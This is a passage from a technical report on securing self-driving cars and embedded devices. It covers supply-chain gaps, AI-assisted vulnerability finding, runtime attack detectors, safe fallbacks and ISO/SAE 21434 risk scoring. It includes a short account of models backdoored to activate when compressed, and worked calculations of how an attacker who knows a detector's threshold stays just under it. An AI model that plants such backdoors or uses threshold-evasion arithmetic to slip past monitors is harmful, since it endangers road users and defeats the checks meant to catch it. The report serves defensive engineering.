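The first is uneven enforcement. The main driving computer usually has secure boot and a hardware root of trust, but the sensors connected to it may have neither. If nothing checks the code running on a laser scanner, altered firmware can send data to a well-protected computer indefinitely. Secure boot in the sensor, combined with attestation, would close this gap.

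Those measures don't help with the second gap, malicious code inserted before signing, for instance by a compromised firmware supplier. The manufacturer has unknowingly approved and signed the version containing the implant, so it passes secure boot's signature check and its fingerprint matches the approved list used for attestation.

The third gap is data that the signature doesn't cover, such as calibration tables, settings and maintenance functions. A laser scanner uses its calibration to convert each echo into a position. If an attacker changes a stored angle by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears 87 centimetres to one side, even though the code is unchanged. Similarly, some glucose sensors let the patient enter a finger-prick result as a correction, so malware on the phone could enter a false result and shift later readings without changing the sensor's firmware.

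A manufacturer can also sign calibration data, but the values differ between sensors and may change after a repair, so workshops would need permission to approve new ones. Someone who stole a workshop's credentials could then approve false values. Limiting how far a value can move in one adjustment would reduce the harm.

Hallyburton and Pajic recommend protecting the sensor's own software first, then adding attestation, and treating comparisons between sensors as a secondary measure. That order makes sense against an implant, but comparing sensors is more useful against false light signals from the roadside, because they leave the sensor's software intact.

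### What supplier audits and inventories add

Only checks on the supplier can catch malicious code before the manufacturer signs it. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest vetting suppliers, buying from more than one and having independent specialists audit the firmware. An auditor might still miss a small implant among legitimate signal-processing code. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) names in-toto and Scudo, which extend Uptane by recording who carried out each step of the software's production. These records can expose a file that someone swapped between two steps, but not a malicious change by an authorised programmer.

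Learned models need their own checks because some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. Attackers can also prepare a model that behaves normally until a developer compresses it for a small device by rounding its weights, which activates a hidden behaviour. A carmaker therefore has to test and sign both the original model and the compressed version that goes into the car.

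A software inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the components in a product, so a manufacturer can see which of its products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. It doesn't reveal an implant, since no supplier would list one. Tracking libraries matters because device makers share so much code. *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities*, a 2020 presentation by the security company Forescout, reported that 88% of embedded projects reuse source code and warned that fixes might never reach every maker's firmware. SecurityWeek describes a further problem, silent patching, in which developers fix a flaw without publishing an identifier for it. A manufacturer that compares its inventory with public lists of flaws would then miss the flaw.

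### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has made flaws in embedded software much quicker to find, using methods that are also available to attackers. In November 2026, Forescout reported that an AI system had helped its researchers find 99 flaws in 90 hours, in ten widely used programs that connect embedded devices to networks. They estimated that the work would otherwise have taken nine months, according to *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026). If nine months means about 1,500 working hours, the AI made the search roughly 17 times faster.

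Fixes have not kept pace. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models, had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports these figures from the project's public register:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not yet marked as fixed | 4,866 |
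| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the flaws that had reached maintainers were marked as fixed. According to the security firm VulnCheck, which analysed the register, nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes had been added since September.

These figures cover all kinds of open-source software, not just vehicle software. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, they also exclude flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

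Many reports are also wrong. The maintainer of cURL, a program for transferring data, examined 34 and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the bottleneck is human review, which separates real flaws from false reports. By October, the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

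AI can also write fixes, but less reliably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. In a braking program, an unintended change could cause a crash even without an attacker. Newer models may do better.

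Even a correct fix takes time to reach a device. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), Google's AI found the boot flaw in May, and developers added the correction to the public code on 15 October. The server maker HPE lists corrected firmware dated 11 to 13 November, at least 27 days later. Until then, anyone could work out the flaw by comparing the old and new code, but HPE's customers had no update to install. In *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic expects the fix to take months to reach all affected machines.

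Cars and medical devices are harder to update than servers. The average car on US roads is almost 13 years old, and manufacturers may no longer have the tools or suppliers to change the software in cars that old. A pacemaker can stay in a patient's body for ten years or more. In 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and patients had to visit a clinic to get it. The manufacturer estimated from earlier updates that 0.003% of the devices, or about 14, would stop working completely. Doctors had to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack, although no attacks had been reported.

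Manufacturers can need fewer patches later if they write new code in a language such as Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Higgins and colleagues also mention CHERI, a processor design that limits which memory each part of a program can reach. Neither helps a car already on the road, so designers may have to switch off a vulnerable connection in older products or block it at the gateway. Buyers should ask how many years of security updates the price includes.

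### Which attacks each control leaves open

In the table, "partly" means a control stops some versions of an attack or makes it harder. "Yes" assumes the attacker has neither stolen the keys nor taken over the genuine sender. False signals and altered scenes affect what a sensor measures, before any of these controls can act.

| Control | Malware from outside | Forged CAN messages | Tampering on a sensor link | Implant or model backdoor added before signing | Rowhammer | Voltage glitching | Model theft through emissions | False signals and altered scenes |
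|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot with a hardware root of trust | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly, if the chip detects glitches | Open | Open |
| Signed updates | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Network separation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly, with separate memory | Open | Open | Open |
| Authenticated CAN | Partly | Yes | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
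| Authenticated sensor links | Open | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Attestation | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Supplier audits and inventories | Partly | Open | Open | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Patching | Partly | Open | Open | Partly, once someone finds it | Open | Open | Open | Open |

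## Detecting an attack while the machine runs and failing safely

Some attacks get past every preventive control. Runtime defences monitor the operating machine for the effects of these attacks. They must distinguish an attack from ordinary noise early enough for the machine to respond safely.

### Monitoring the network

An intrusion detection system learns the normal pattern of traffic on a vehicle's network and raises an alarm when messages differ from it. This works well on a CAN bus because most messages repeat on a fixed schedule. If a control unit sends the car's speed every 20 milliseconds, the other units receive 50 speed messages a second. An attacker who adds false messages at the same rate raises the count to 100, and a simple counter can detect that in a fraction of a second.

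A more careful attacker first silences the real control unit, then sends false messages at the normal rate. In 2016, Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin of the University of Michigan showed how to detect this too. Every control unit's clock runs slightly fast or slow, so the timing of messages identifies the unit that sent them. Two years later, researchers at the University of Washington got past this check by adjusting the timing of their messages to imitate the silenced unit's clock.

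Network monitoring is of little use against RoboTack or the laser-scanner implant, because in both attacks the real driving computer sends the dangerous command on its normal schedule.

### Checking readings against physical laws

A sensor reading can be in the right format and still be physically impossible. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a reading that puts it 5 metres further along the road after that time must be wrong. Akowuah and Kong use the term "physical invariant" for a property that always holds because a system obeys physical laws.

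*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) is an early detector of this kind for drones and cars. Its drone model has 12 equations that relate the forces from the rotors to the drone's position, speed, tilt and rotation. The equations are the same for all four-rotor drones, and test flights supply the values that differ, such as mass and drag. During flight, an extended Kalman filter uses the motor commands to predict each sensor reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual. SAVIOR adds up the residuals over time because an attacker can keep each one small.

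In tests on a drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%. An earlier detector, which used simpler linear equations and a fixed time window, had a false alarm rate of about 40% at a similar detection rate. SAVIOR detected a false satellite position after 0.2 seconds and, on a small car, a false camera image after 0.1 seconds. It used about 5.4% of the drone's processor time.

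Strong wind can cause false alarms because it moves the drone in ways the motor commands alone would not. In simulation, adding a wind sensor solved this problem. The detector also needs protection, because malware that controls the operating system beneath it can falsify the data it receives.

### Adding up small errors

A cumulative sum can detect an error that a test of single readings misses. Suppose a camera takes 15 frames a second, its normal error has a standard deviation of sigma, and an attacker makes every reading one sigma too high. Ignoring noise, each residual is one sigma, so a test with a threshold of three sigma raises no alarm.

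A cumulative sum instead carries the residuals forward from frame to frame:

new sum = max(0, old sum + residual − 0.5)

All values are in sigma. Subtracting 0.5 keeps the sum near zero when there is no attack. Under attack, each frame adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the sum reaches a threshold of 5 after ten frames, or 0.67 seconds.

Real readings also contain noise, which sometimes pushes a residual above three sigma. The single-frame test would therefore detect this attack, but after 2.9 seconds on average. It would also raise a false alarm about every 49 seconds, counting only errors in this direction. The cumulative sum detects the attack sooner and raises slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 63 seconds.

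Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. For a threshold h, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of frames between false alarms as 2 × (e^(h + 1.166) − h − 2.166).

| Threshold (sigma) | Frames until detection, without noise | Delay | Distance travelled at 15 metres per second | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
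| 3 | 6 | 0.40 seconds | 6 metres | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 10 | 0.67 seconds | 10 metres | 1 minute |
| 8 | 16 | 1.07 seconds | 16 metres | 21 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 1.33 seconds | 20 metres | 2.6 hours |

Doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. The table's figures are calculated for bell-curve noise that is independent from frame to frame. Real object detectors often make the same mistake for several frames in a row, which would cause more false alarms. The figures also cover only one object, and a car may track dozens.

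Short attacks can end before the sum reaches the threshold. RoboTack's shortest shifting phase lasts four frames, which would raise the sum to 2 at most without noise.

### Attackers who know the threshold

An attacker who knows the formula can calculate the largest error that won't raise an alarm. If they replace the camera's reading completely, noise included, they can start with one error of just under 5.5 sigma, which brings the sum almost to 5. They can then keep every later residual at 0.5 sigma, and the sum stays just below the threshold for as long as the attack lasts.

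The error grows because the Kalman filter moves its estimate towards each false reading. If one sigma is 0.3 metres and the filter adds a fifth of each residual to its estimate, a residual of half a sigma shifts the estimate by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 metres per frame. At 15 frames a second, that is 0.45 metres per second, so after four seconds the estimate is wrong by at least 1.8 metres, about half the width of a lane.

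Quinonez and colleagues tested both detectors against attackers of this kind. When a simulated attacker falsified a drone's altitude for 20 seconds, the drone with the earlier detector crashed. With SAVIOR, the altitude changed slowly and the drone recovered when the attack ended. Neither detector caught the attacker, but SAVIOR's more accurate predictions limited the attacker to small errors. A longer attack might have done more damage.

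### Comparing one sensor with another

A slow drift can mislead the filter's prediction, but a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control still measures the true position. *Shared Reality* (Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues, 2021) showed that slow, persistent attacks could get past SAVIOR and added a check that compares two sensors. In the design, a small vehicle follows another and measures its distance and sideways offset with both a camera and a laser scanner. A cumulative sum tracks the difference between the two sensors' measurements. In the example above, the false camera position would move 0.45 metres further from the scanner's measurement every second. The researchers recommend using SAVIOR and this check together to detect both abrupt and slow attacks.

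The second source can be a different kind of measurement. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using detected lane markings to check a car's estimated position. If satellite spoofing makes the car drift sideways, its estimated position no longer matches its position between the lane markings.

A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong, but not which one. Comparing them can also fail if an attacker deceives both. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object designed so that both a camera and a LiDAR miss it. The system can also check each sensor's data for internal consistency. For example, a real car blocks laser beams from reaching the road directly behind it, so a LiDAR that detects both the car and that stretch of road may be receiving false points.

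### Estimating trust across several vehicles

With more than two sources, software can estimate how far to trust each one. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, do this for vehicles and roadside sensors that send their detected objects to a shared computer. MATE, short for Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, keeps two running totals for each participant: α for evidence that its reports are right and β for evidence that they are wrong. The average trust is

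trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Suppose a new participant starts with α = 1 and β = 1, so its trust is 0.5. After eight reports that match those of trusted participants, α is 9 and trust is 0.9. If one contradiction counted the same as one match, it would lower trust to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. MATE can give contradictions more weight, and with a weight of five, trust would fall to 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6. The real system also weights each piece of evidence by how reliable its source is, and trust gradually becomes less certain when no new evidence arrives.

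MATE uses each participant's LiDAR data to estimate which areas that participant can see. It lowers its trust in a participant for missing an object only if the object should have been visible, so missing a pedestrian hidden behind a bus doesn't reduce trust. Participants with low trust have less influence on the shared estimate of each object's position. MATE also estimates trust in each object, so it can flag an object that only a distrusted participant reports.

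Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE on simulated junctions with four participants. When one participant reported false stationary objects, MATE removed 94% of the error that the attack added to the shared picture. When two reported false moving objects, it removed an average of 76%. In a third test, one participant hid two real objects. The others still detected them, so the shared picture hardly changed, but MATE quickly lowered its trust estimate for the attacker. The reported accuracy of nearly 90% measures how close the trust estimates came to their ideal values, not the share of attackers that MATE caught.

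MATE works less well if several attackers report the same false object, because their reports support one another. It also can't check an object that only one participant can see, which would be common on a quiet road. The tests didn't cover attackers who lie about which areas they can see. MATE compares different viewpoints, so the results don't show how well it would work with a single car's camera and LiDAR.

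### Signatures of attacks on small cars

Some attacks also affect how fast a car's computer runs. In March 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* measured these effects on a small robot car that followed a track using one camera. The researchers tested each attack ten times, each time with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack.

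| Attack | Average steering deviation (normal: 0.02) | Processing time per frame | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False steering output | 0.72 | +2% | Almost unchanged |
| Synthetic camera images | 0.34 | +9% | −1% |
| False lane lines projected onto the floor | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |
| Adversarial image, computed in one step | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Adversarial image, computed in ten steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
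| Dropped frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |

A monitor could use these differences to choose a response. If the frame rate suddenly falls, for example, the monitor should discard old images and give the driving software priority. A steady steering error at normal speed instead suggests false commands or a false scene.

The study didn't test a detector, so it gives no detection or false alarm rates. The average for false steering output is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.22. Projected lines would be difficult to tell from synthetic images because their effects are so similar. The most conspicuous signature, the slowing of the car during the ten-step attack, is easy to avoid. The car slowed because its own computer had to calculate each adversarial image, but an attacker could prepare a pattern in advance or use separate hardware, as RoboTack does. On a real road, a monitor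 would also have to distinguish a false steering command from the steering needed for an ordinary bend.

Tsai and colleagues tested detectors on a small car. In one experiment, they blinded its depth camera with a laser and trained seven types of model to recognise the attack. The best detected 89.4% of attack samples in cross-validation, in which each part of the data in turn serves as the test set. Its precision of 80.1% implies that it also flagged about 22% of normal samples. When the team chose an alarm threshold on one part of the data, the model missed none of 13,902 attack samples and flagged 155 of 3,893 normal ones, or 4%. This result is less reliable because it comes from only that part. Even at 4%, a detector that ran ten times a second would raise a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average, so it would need to combine many samples before acting.

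In their other experiment, the car's computer regularly compared a cryptographic fingerprint of the object detector's files with a trusted value. It detected every change at checking intervals of one, three and five seconds. In one run, it detected the tampering within 0.03 seconds and restored the original files 0.002 seconds later. Like other periodic file checks, this method gives malware time to act between checks and can't detect Rowhammer attacks, which leave the files unchanged. Tsai and colleagues don't report results for an attacker who adapts to either detector.

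### A simple controller that takes over

After detecting the altered files, the car switched to a trusted backup of its perception software and kept driving. Ten seconds after the attack began, it stopped correctly at a stop sign. This kind of fallback depends on detecting the attack. If the cause is an adversarial pattern on the road rather than altered files, a backup that runs the same model could make the same mistake.

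Another design, Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, doesn't need to detect the attack. A complex controller, possibly a learned one, normally runs the machine. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident, whatever caused the danger.

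Suppose the car approaches a stalled van at 15 metres per second and needs 37.5 metres to stop comfortably. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car can travel 0.4 × 15 = 6 metres before it starts to slow down. The simple controller must therefore take over by the time the van is 43.5 metres away. If it takes over much earlier, it will often interrupt normal driving, and passengers or operators may want to switch it off.

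This guarantee depends on the measured distance being correct. If malware adds 20 metres to it, the simple controller takes over when the van is only 23.5 metres away. The car travels 6 metres during the delay, which leaves 17.5 metres, so it must brake at 15² ÷ (2 × 17.5) = 6.4 metres per second squared. That may be impossible on a wet road. The monitor and the simple controller therefore need a sensor, and preferably a computer, that the complex controller doesn't share. GlucOS's insulin limits also depend on correct readings.

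### When stopping isn't safe

The right fallback depends on what the machine is doing when an attack is detected:

| Situation | If the machine simply stops | Safer fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a quiet street | Usually safe | Brake gently in its lane | Working brakes |
| Car on a motorway | Following traffic may hit it | Slow down and move to the hard shoulder | Sensors to the side and rear |
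| Airliner | Impossible in flight | Fly on with the remaining instruments and land | Independent instruments and a crew |
| Small drone | Falls if its motors stop | Land slowly, away from people | Reliable attitude and height |
| Insulin pump | Glucose rises, and acids can build up dangerously within hours | Return to a preset background dose and alert the patient | A dose the attacker can't change |

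At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. If it also has to change lanes, some of its perception software must keep working during that time. A backup that just applies the brakes is suitable only for cars that stay off motorways.

A preset background dose isn't always safe either, because the pump should pause insulin if the patient's glucose is already low. With falsified sensor readings, the pump can't determine whether to pause, so the patient needs an alarm and a finger-prick test.

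Some researchers want the machine to continue its task during an attack. *SpecGuard* (2024) does this for drones and ground robots with a recovery controller trained to respect limits such as altitude and speed. Continuing the task avoids an unnecessary landing, but a learned controller is harder to verify than a simple one.

### Stopping vehicles on purpose

A machine that stops whenever something seems wrong gives attackers an easy way to stop it. The laser-scanner implant stopped a tactical vehicle by cutting off the sensor's data, and a jammer could bring down a drone that lands whenever it loses its satellite position. Attackers may not need to interfere with a sensor at all. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes nine weaknesses in three open-source planning programs that make the software too cautious. Harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road, could make a car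 stop or give up a manoeuvre.

In 2023, activists in San Francisco did something similar on real streets, immobilising Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no technical knowledge, and each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone.

An attacker could also overload the remote workers who help stopped cars. If 100 robotaxis stop at once and 20 workers need three minutes for each, the last car stays stopped for 15 minutes. A similar overload happened without an attacker in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark junctions that replies were delayed, and some cars blocked traffic.

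False alarms could disrupt a large fleet. If 4,000 cars each drove for ten hours a day and stopped whenever a cumulative sum reached 10 sigma, one false alarm per car every 2.6 hours would cause about 15,000 unnecessary stops a day. Hatami and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't make decisions on its own in a safety-critical system. A car could respond to a first alarm by slowing down and leaving a larger gap, and stop only if an independent sensor confirms the danger or the alarm persists.

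A car that stops using a sensor after an alarm gives attackers another opening. An attacker could send crude false signals to a working LiDAR until the car ignores it, then use a printed pattern to hide an obstacle from the camera. Designers can reduce this risk by lowering a sensor's influence gradually and making the car slow down whenever it has fewer independent sensors.

Stop commands sent over the network need stricter protection, because one command could halt a whole fleet. The operator can require two people to approve each command and can send it to a few cars at a time. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* also suggests keeping tamper-proof logs based on physical checks. If many cars stop at the same place after similar sensor disagreements, these logs could help investigators recognise an attack that would look like an ordinary fault in any single car.

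## Scoring the risk, testing the defences and meeting the rules

No manufacturer can afford every defence against every attack, so engineers rank the threats and deal with the worst first. For cars, most of them follow ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles (ISO/SAE, 2021). Its procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), can supply the ranking that STPA-Sec leaves out.

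### How the standard rates a threat

The analyst starts with a damage scenario, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) defines as a harmful consequence that involves a vehicle or its function and affects a road user. The analyst rates its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. On the safety scale, negligible means no injuries and severe means life-threatening or fatal ones.

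The second rating is attack feasibility, or how easily somebody could cause the damage. The most detailed of the standard's three example methods adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) both reproduce the values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
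| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A low total means an easy attack. Up to 13 points gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An example matrix then combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5:

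| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If several attack paths lead to the same threat, the threat gets the rating of the easiest one.

Manufacturers may change these values, so two companies' scores aren't necessarily comparable. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of attacks on cameras, leaves out elapsed time, which can be worth 19 points. It also adds its own scoring of 0 points for black-box attacks, 5 for grey-box and 11 for white-box, which is a sensible way to fit AI models into the scheme.

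The standard's two simpler methods work badly for many of the attacks on AI-driven cars. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, and rates the feasibility of any attack that needs physical access as very low. The other uses four measures from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 with this method, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give the same rating to extracting a whole fleet's key through an open debug port as to extracting a key from a well-tested security chip.

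### Four attacks on one car

Suppose an analyst scores four attacks on a self-driving car with cameras, a LiDAR and secret driving software. Each attacker has to adapt published research to this car. All four attacks could kill somebody, so the impact is severe throughout. The points below are illustrative judgements:

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
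|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Rowhammer on the driving computer | 17 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 36 | Very low | 2 |
| Malware on the camera link | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 38 | Very low | 2 |
| Implant in the LiDAR's firmware | 17 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 44 | Very low | 2 |

The sign attack requires a printer and access to a public road. Rowhammer requires no special equipment, but the attacker must first get code onto the driving computer and then find weak cells in a type of memory that the published attacks didn't cover. The camera malware requires confidential knowledge of the driving software and time with the car, perhaps in a workshop. Breier and Hou rate this access as a moderate window of opportunity. The implant requires knowledge of the scanner's firmware and access to its supplier.

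If somebody has published a working kit for each attack on this model of car, the next attacker needs less time and skill and no secret knowledge. The opportunity and equipment needed stay the same.

| Attack | Total without a kit | Total with a kit | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | 11 | 2 | High | 5 |
| Malware on the camera link | 38 | 12 | High | 5 |
| Rowhammer on the driving computer | 36 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
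| Implant in the LiDAR's firmware | 44 | 18 | Medium | 4 |

The camera malware moves above Rowhammer and joins the sign at the top. Breier and Hou recommend scoring hardware attacks for such a follower from the start, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time. Their example is an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb a computer's start-up check. It scores 27 points, or very low, for the first attacker. For a follower, it scores 11 with their own car, 15 in a workshop and 21 as a stranger who has to remove the part unnoticed. The same attack can therefore receive any of the four ratings, depending on who carries it out and how they get access to the part.

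The order also changes if the attacker is an insider. If the LiDAR attacker works for the firmware supplier, the attack might take a month and the window of opportunity would be rated easy. The implant's total then falls from 44 to 22 and its risk rises to 3, which moves it from last place to second in the first table.

A small change in the estimated time can also change the risk score. The sign gets 4 points for time if the attacker needs up to a month, but 17 if they need five weeks. The extra 13 points would raise its total to 24 and cut its risk from 5 to 3. Five weeks is quite possible, since most published sign attacks failed on most of the commercial cars in one test. The method has no separate entry for how often an attack works, so an analyst can include unreliability only as extra time. Breier and Hou also warn that sensor spoofing and supply-chain attacks need their own interpretation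 of the five factors, so the scores for the sign and the implant are the least certain.

### A stealthy attack that needs no inside knowledge

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) gives a measured example of this sensitivity. In its simulation, an attacker between a lane-keeping sensor and the steering computer falsifies the car's sideways position. Earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker knew the car's equations and its Kalman filter. This attacker instead records normal traffic on the CAN bus and fits a statistical model that predicts the next reading from earlier readings, the steering command and the car's rate of turn. The false readings stay close to the prediction but are shifted slightly to one side.

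The car moved about 1.25 metres from its intended path, in a lane that allowed 0.9 metres, and spent 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds outside the lane. An attacker with full knowledge of the design did no better. The two scores were nevertheless far apart:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the design | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
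| Has only recorded traffic | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

An analyst relying only on the older research would have scored the threat too low. The test simulated a 380-kilogram electric vehicle at 20 km/h, and the attack transfers only if the car drives much as it did during the recording.

The standard score doesn't account for detection. Random false readings also received a risk of 5, although one intrusion detector flagged 99.9% of them and only 2.1% of the stealthy ones. To correct this, ud din and Ahmed multiply the part of the risk above 1 by the share of attack samples that the best detector misses. This leaves the stealthy attack at 4.91 and lowers the random one to 1.01. But the correction lowers the score too much if the car can't act on the alarm. In the same simulation, freezing the position reading sent the car 64 metres off its path, yet the correction lowered that attack's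 risk from 5 to 2.35 because a detector flagged about two-thirds of the samples. An alarm should lower the score only if tests show that the car then stops or recovers in time.

### When one success reaches a whole fleet

The safety scale ends at fatal injuries, so an attack that could kill one person and one that could kill hundreds are both rated severe. The feasibility points also leave out scale, because they measure the effort needed for one successful attack and not how many vehicles it reaches.

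This matters most for the LiDAR implant. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that the attacker only has to do the work once, since a manufacturer may copy one infected firmware image into every scanner in a production run. If the work takes six months and the run is 50,000 scanners, that is about five minutes of work per car. A device on a camera cable needs a separate garage visit for every car. If a score of 44 points is taken as the difficulty of attacking each car, it is therefore right only for the first infected car. Somebody still has to stand near each vehicle with an emitter, which limits how many can fail at once.

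Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, propose rating the number of vehicles affected as a separate impact. Using British registrations from June 2021, they suggest that a million or more vehicles should count as severe, 300,000 to a million as major, 25,000 to 300,000 as moderate, and fewer as negligible. The Ford Fiesta, with 1.5 million on the road, would be severe, and the Tesla Model X, with 6,104, negligible. These limits suit private cars, but Waymo's fleet of roughly 4,000 would also count as negligible, even though its cars share software and work close together in a few cities. Automotive IQ's *Annex 5 was written for a car. Your fleet isn't one* similarly notes that a haulier may run thousands of near-identical lorries with parts from the same suppliers, so one flaw affects them all.

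Traffic simulation can estimate the harm a cyberattack does to other road users, which an assessment of the attacked vehicle alone would miss. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues model a pile-up after one car brakes suddenly, cars disabled on London's M25 motorway, and a roadside transmitter that announces false speed limits and lane closures. They compare average speed and traffic flow with and without the attack, so an attack that slows a road from 100 to 70 km/h gives a speed ratio of 0.7. They estimate injuries from the change in each vehicle's speed in a collision.

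Breier and Hou deal with the fleet problem by asking for better evidence instead of adding points. For a hardware attack confined to one car, a supplier's evaluation report may be enough. They require test results from production-like hardware if the impact is major or severe and the attack either exposes a secret that many cars share or defeats a check that other protections depend on. Until the evidence arrives, the analyst scores the part as if it had no special resistance. In their example, the key in a security chip has a risk of 2 with a report and 5 without one, even if the supplier states that the chip contains countermeasures.

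### From attack tree to test case

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and divides it into ways to reach it, then into steps. In *Risk Assessment Graphs*, each step has points for the effort it takes. The analyst adds the points when every step must succeed and uses the lowest score when any one step is enough. If gaining a foothold takes 8 points of effort and corrupting the model takes 14, the whole path needs 22. Adding can overstate the effort, because one expert may manage both steps. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* describes software that builds such trees and scores each attack method automatically, but a person still has to check that the steps are possible on the real car.

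Each step at the bottom of the tree can become a test with a starting situation, an interference and a measurable result. For example, the car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stalled van 60 metres ahead. It has 1.5 seconds before comfortable braking is no longer enough. Its brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, so any defence against an attack that hides the van has 1.2 seconds to act.

| Step in the tree | Test | The car passes if |
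|---|---|---|
| A device alters the camera images | Send altered recorded frames over the real link on a bench | The computer rejects them and requests braking within 1.2 seconds |
| The LiDAR's firmware hides the van | Remove the van from the LiDAR data in simulation | The camera alone triggers braking within 1.2 seconds |
| Bit flips corrupt the object detector | Change stored values in a test copy of the model | A check or a separate brake responds within 1.2 seconds |
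| A printed pattern hides the van | Drive towards a soft dummy with the pattern on a track | The car stops before it reaches the dummy |

The third test changes the values directly, so it shows only whether the car survives the corruption. Testers need a separate bench test to find out whether Rowhammer works on the car's memory chips.

No single method covers the whole tree:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
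|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How an error spreads through the software, in thousands of situations | Whether an attacker can get in, or how real sensors and chips behave |
| Hardware on a bench | Real timing, signatures, memory faults and restarts | The effects of sunlight, vibration and a moving target |
| Track tests | Whether the complete car stops in time | Rare situations, high-speed crashes or effects on a fleet |
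| Outside attackers | Routes that the designers overlooked | That no other route exists |

A clean test result is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. If a car passes all 300 simulated runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate in such situations is below 1%. After ten clean runs on a track, the rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. These figures assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but a real attacker looks for cases the testers left out.

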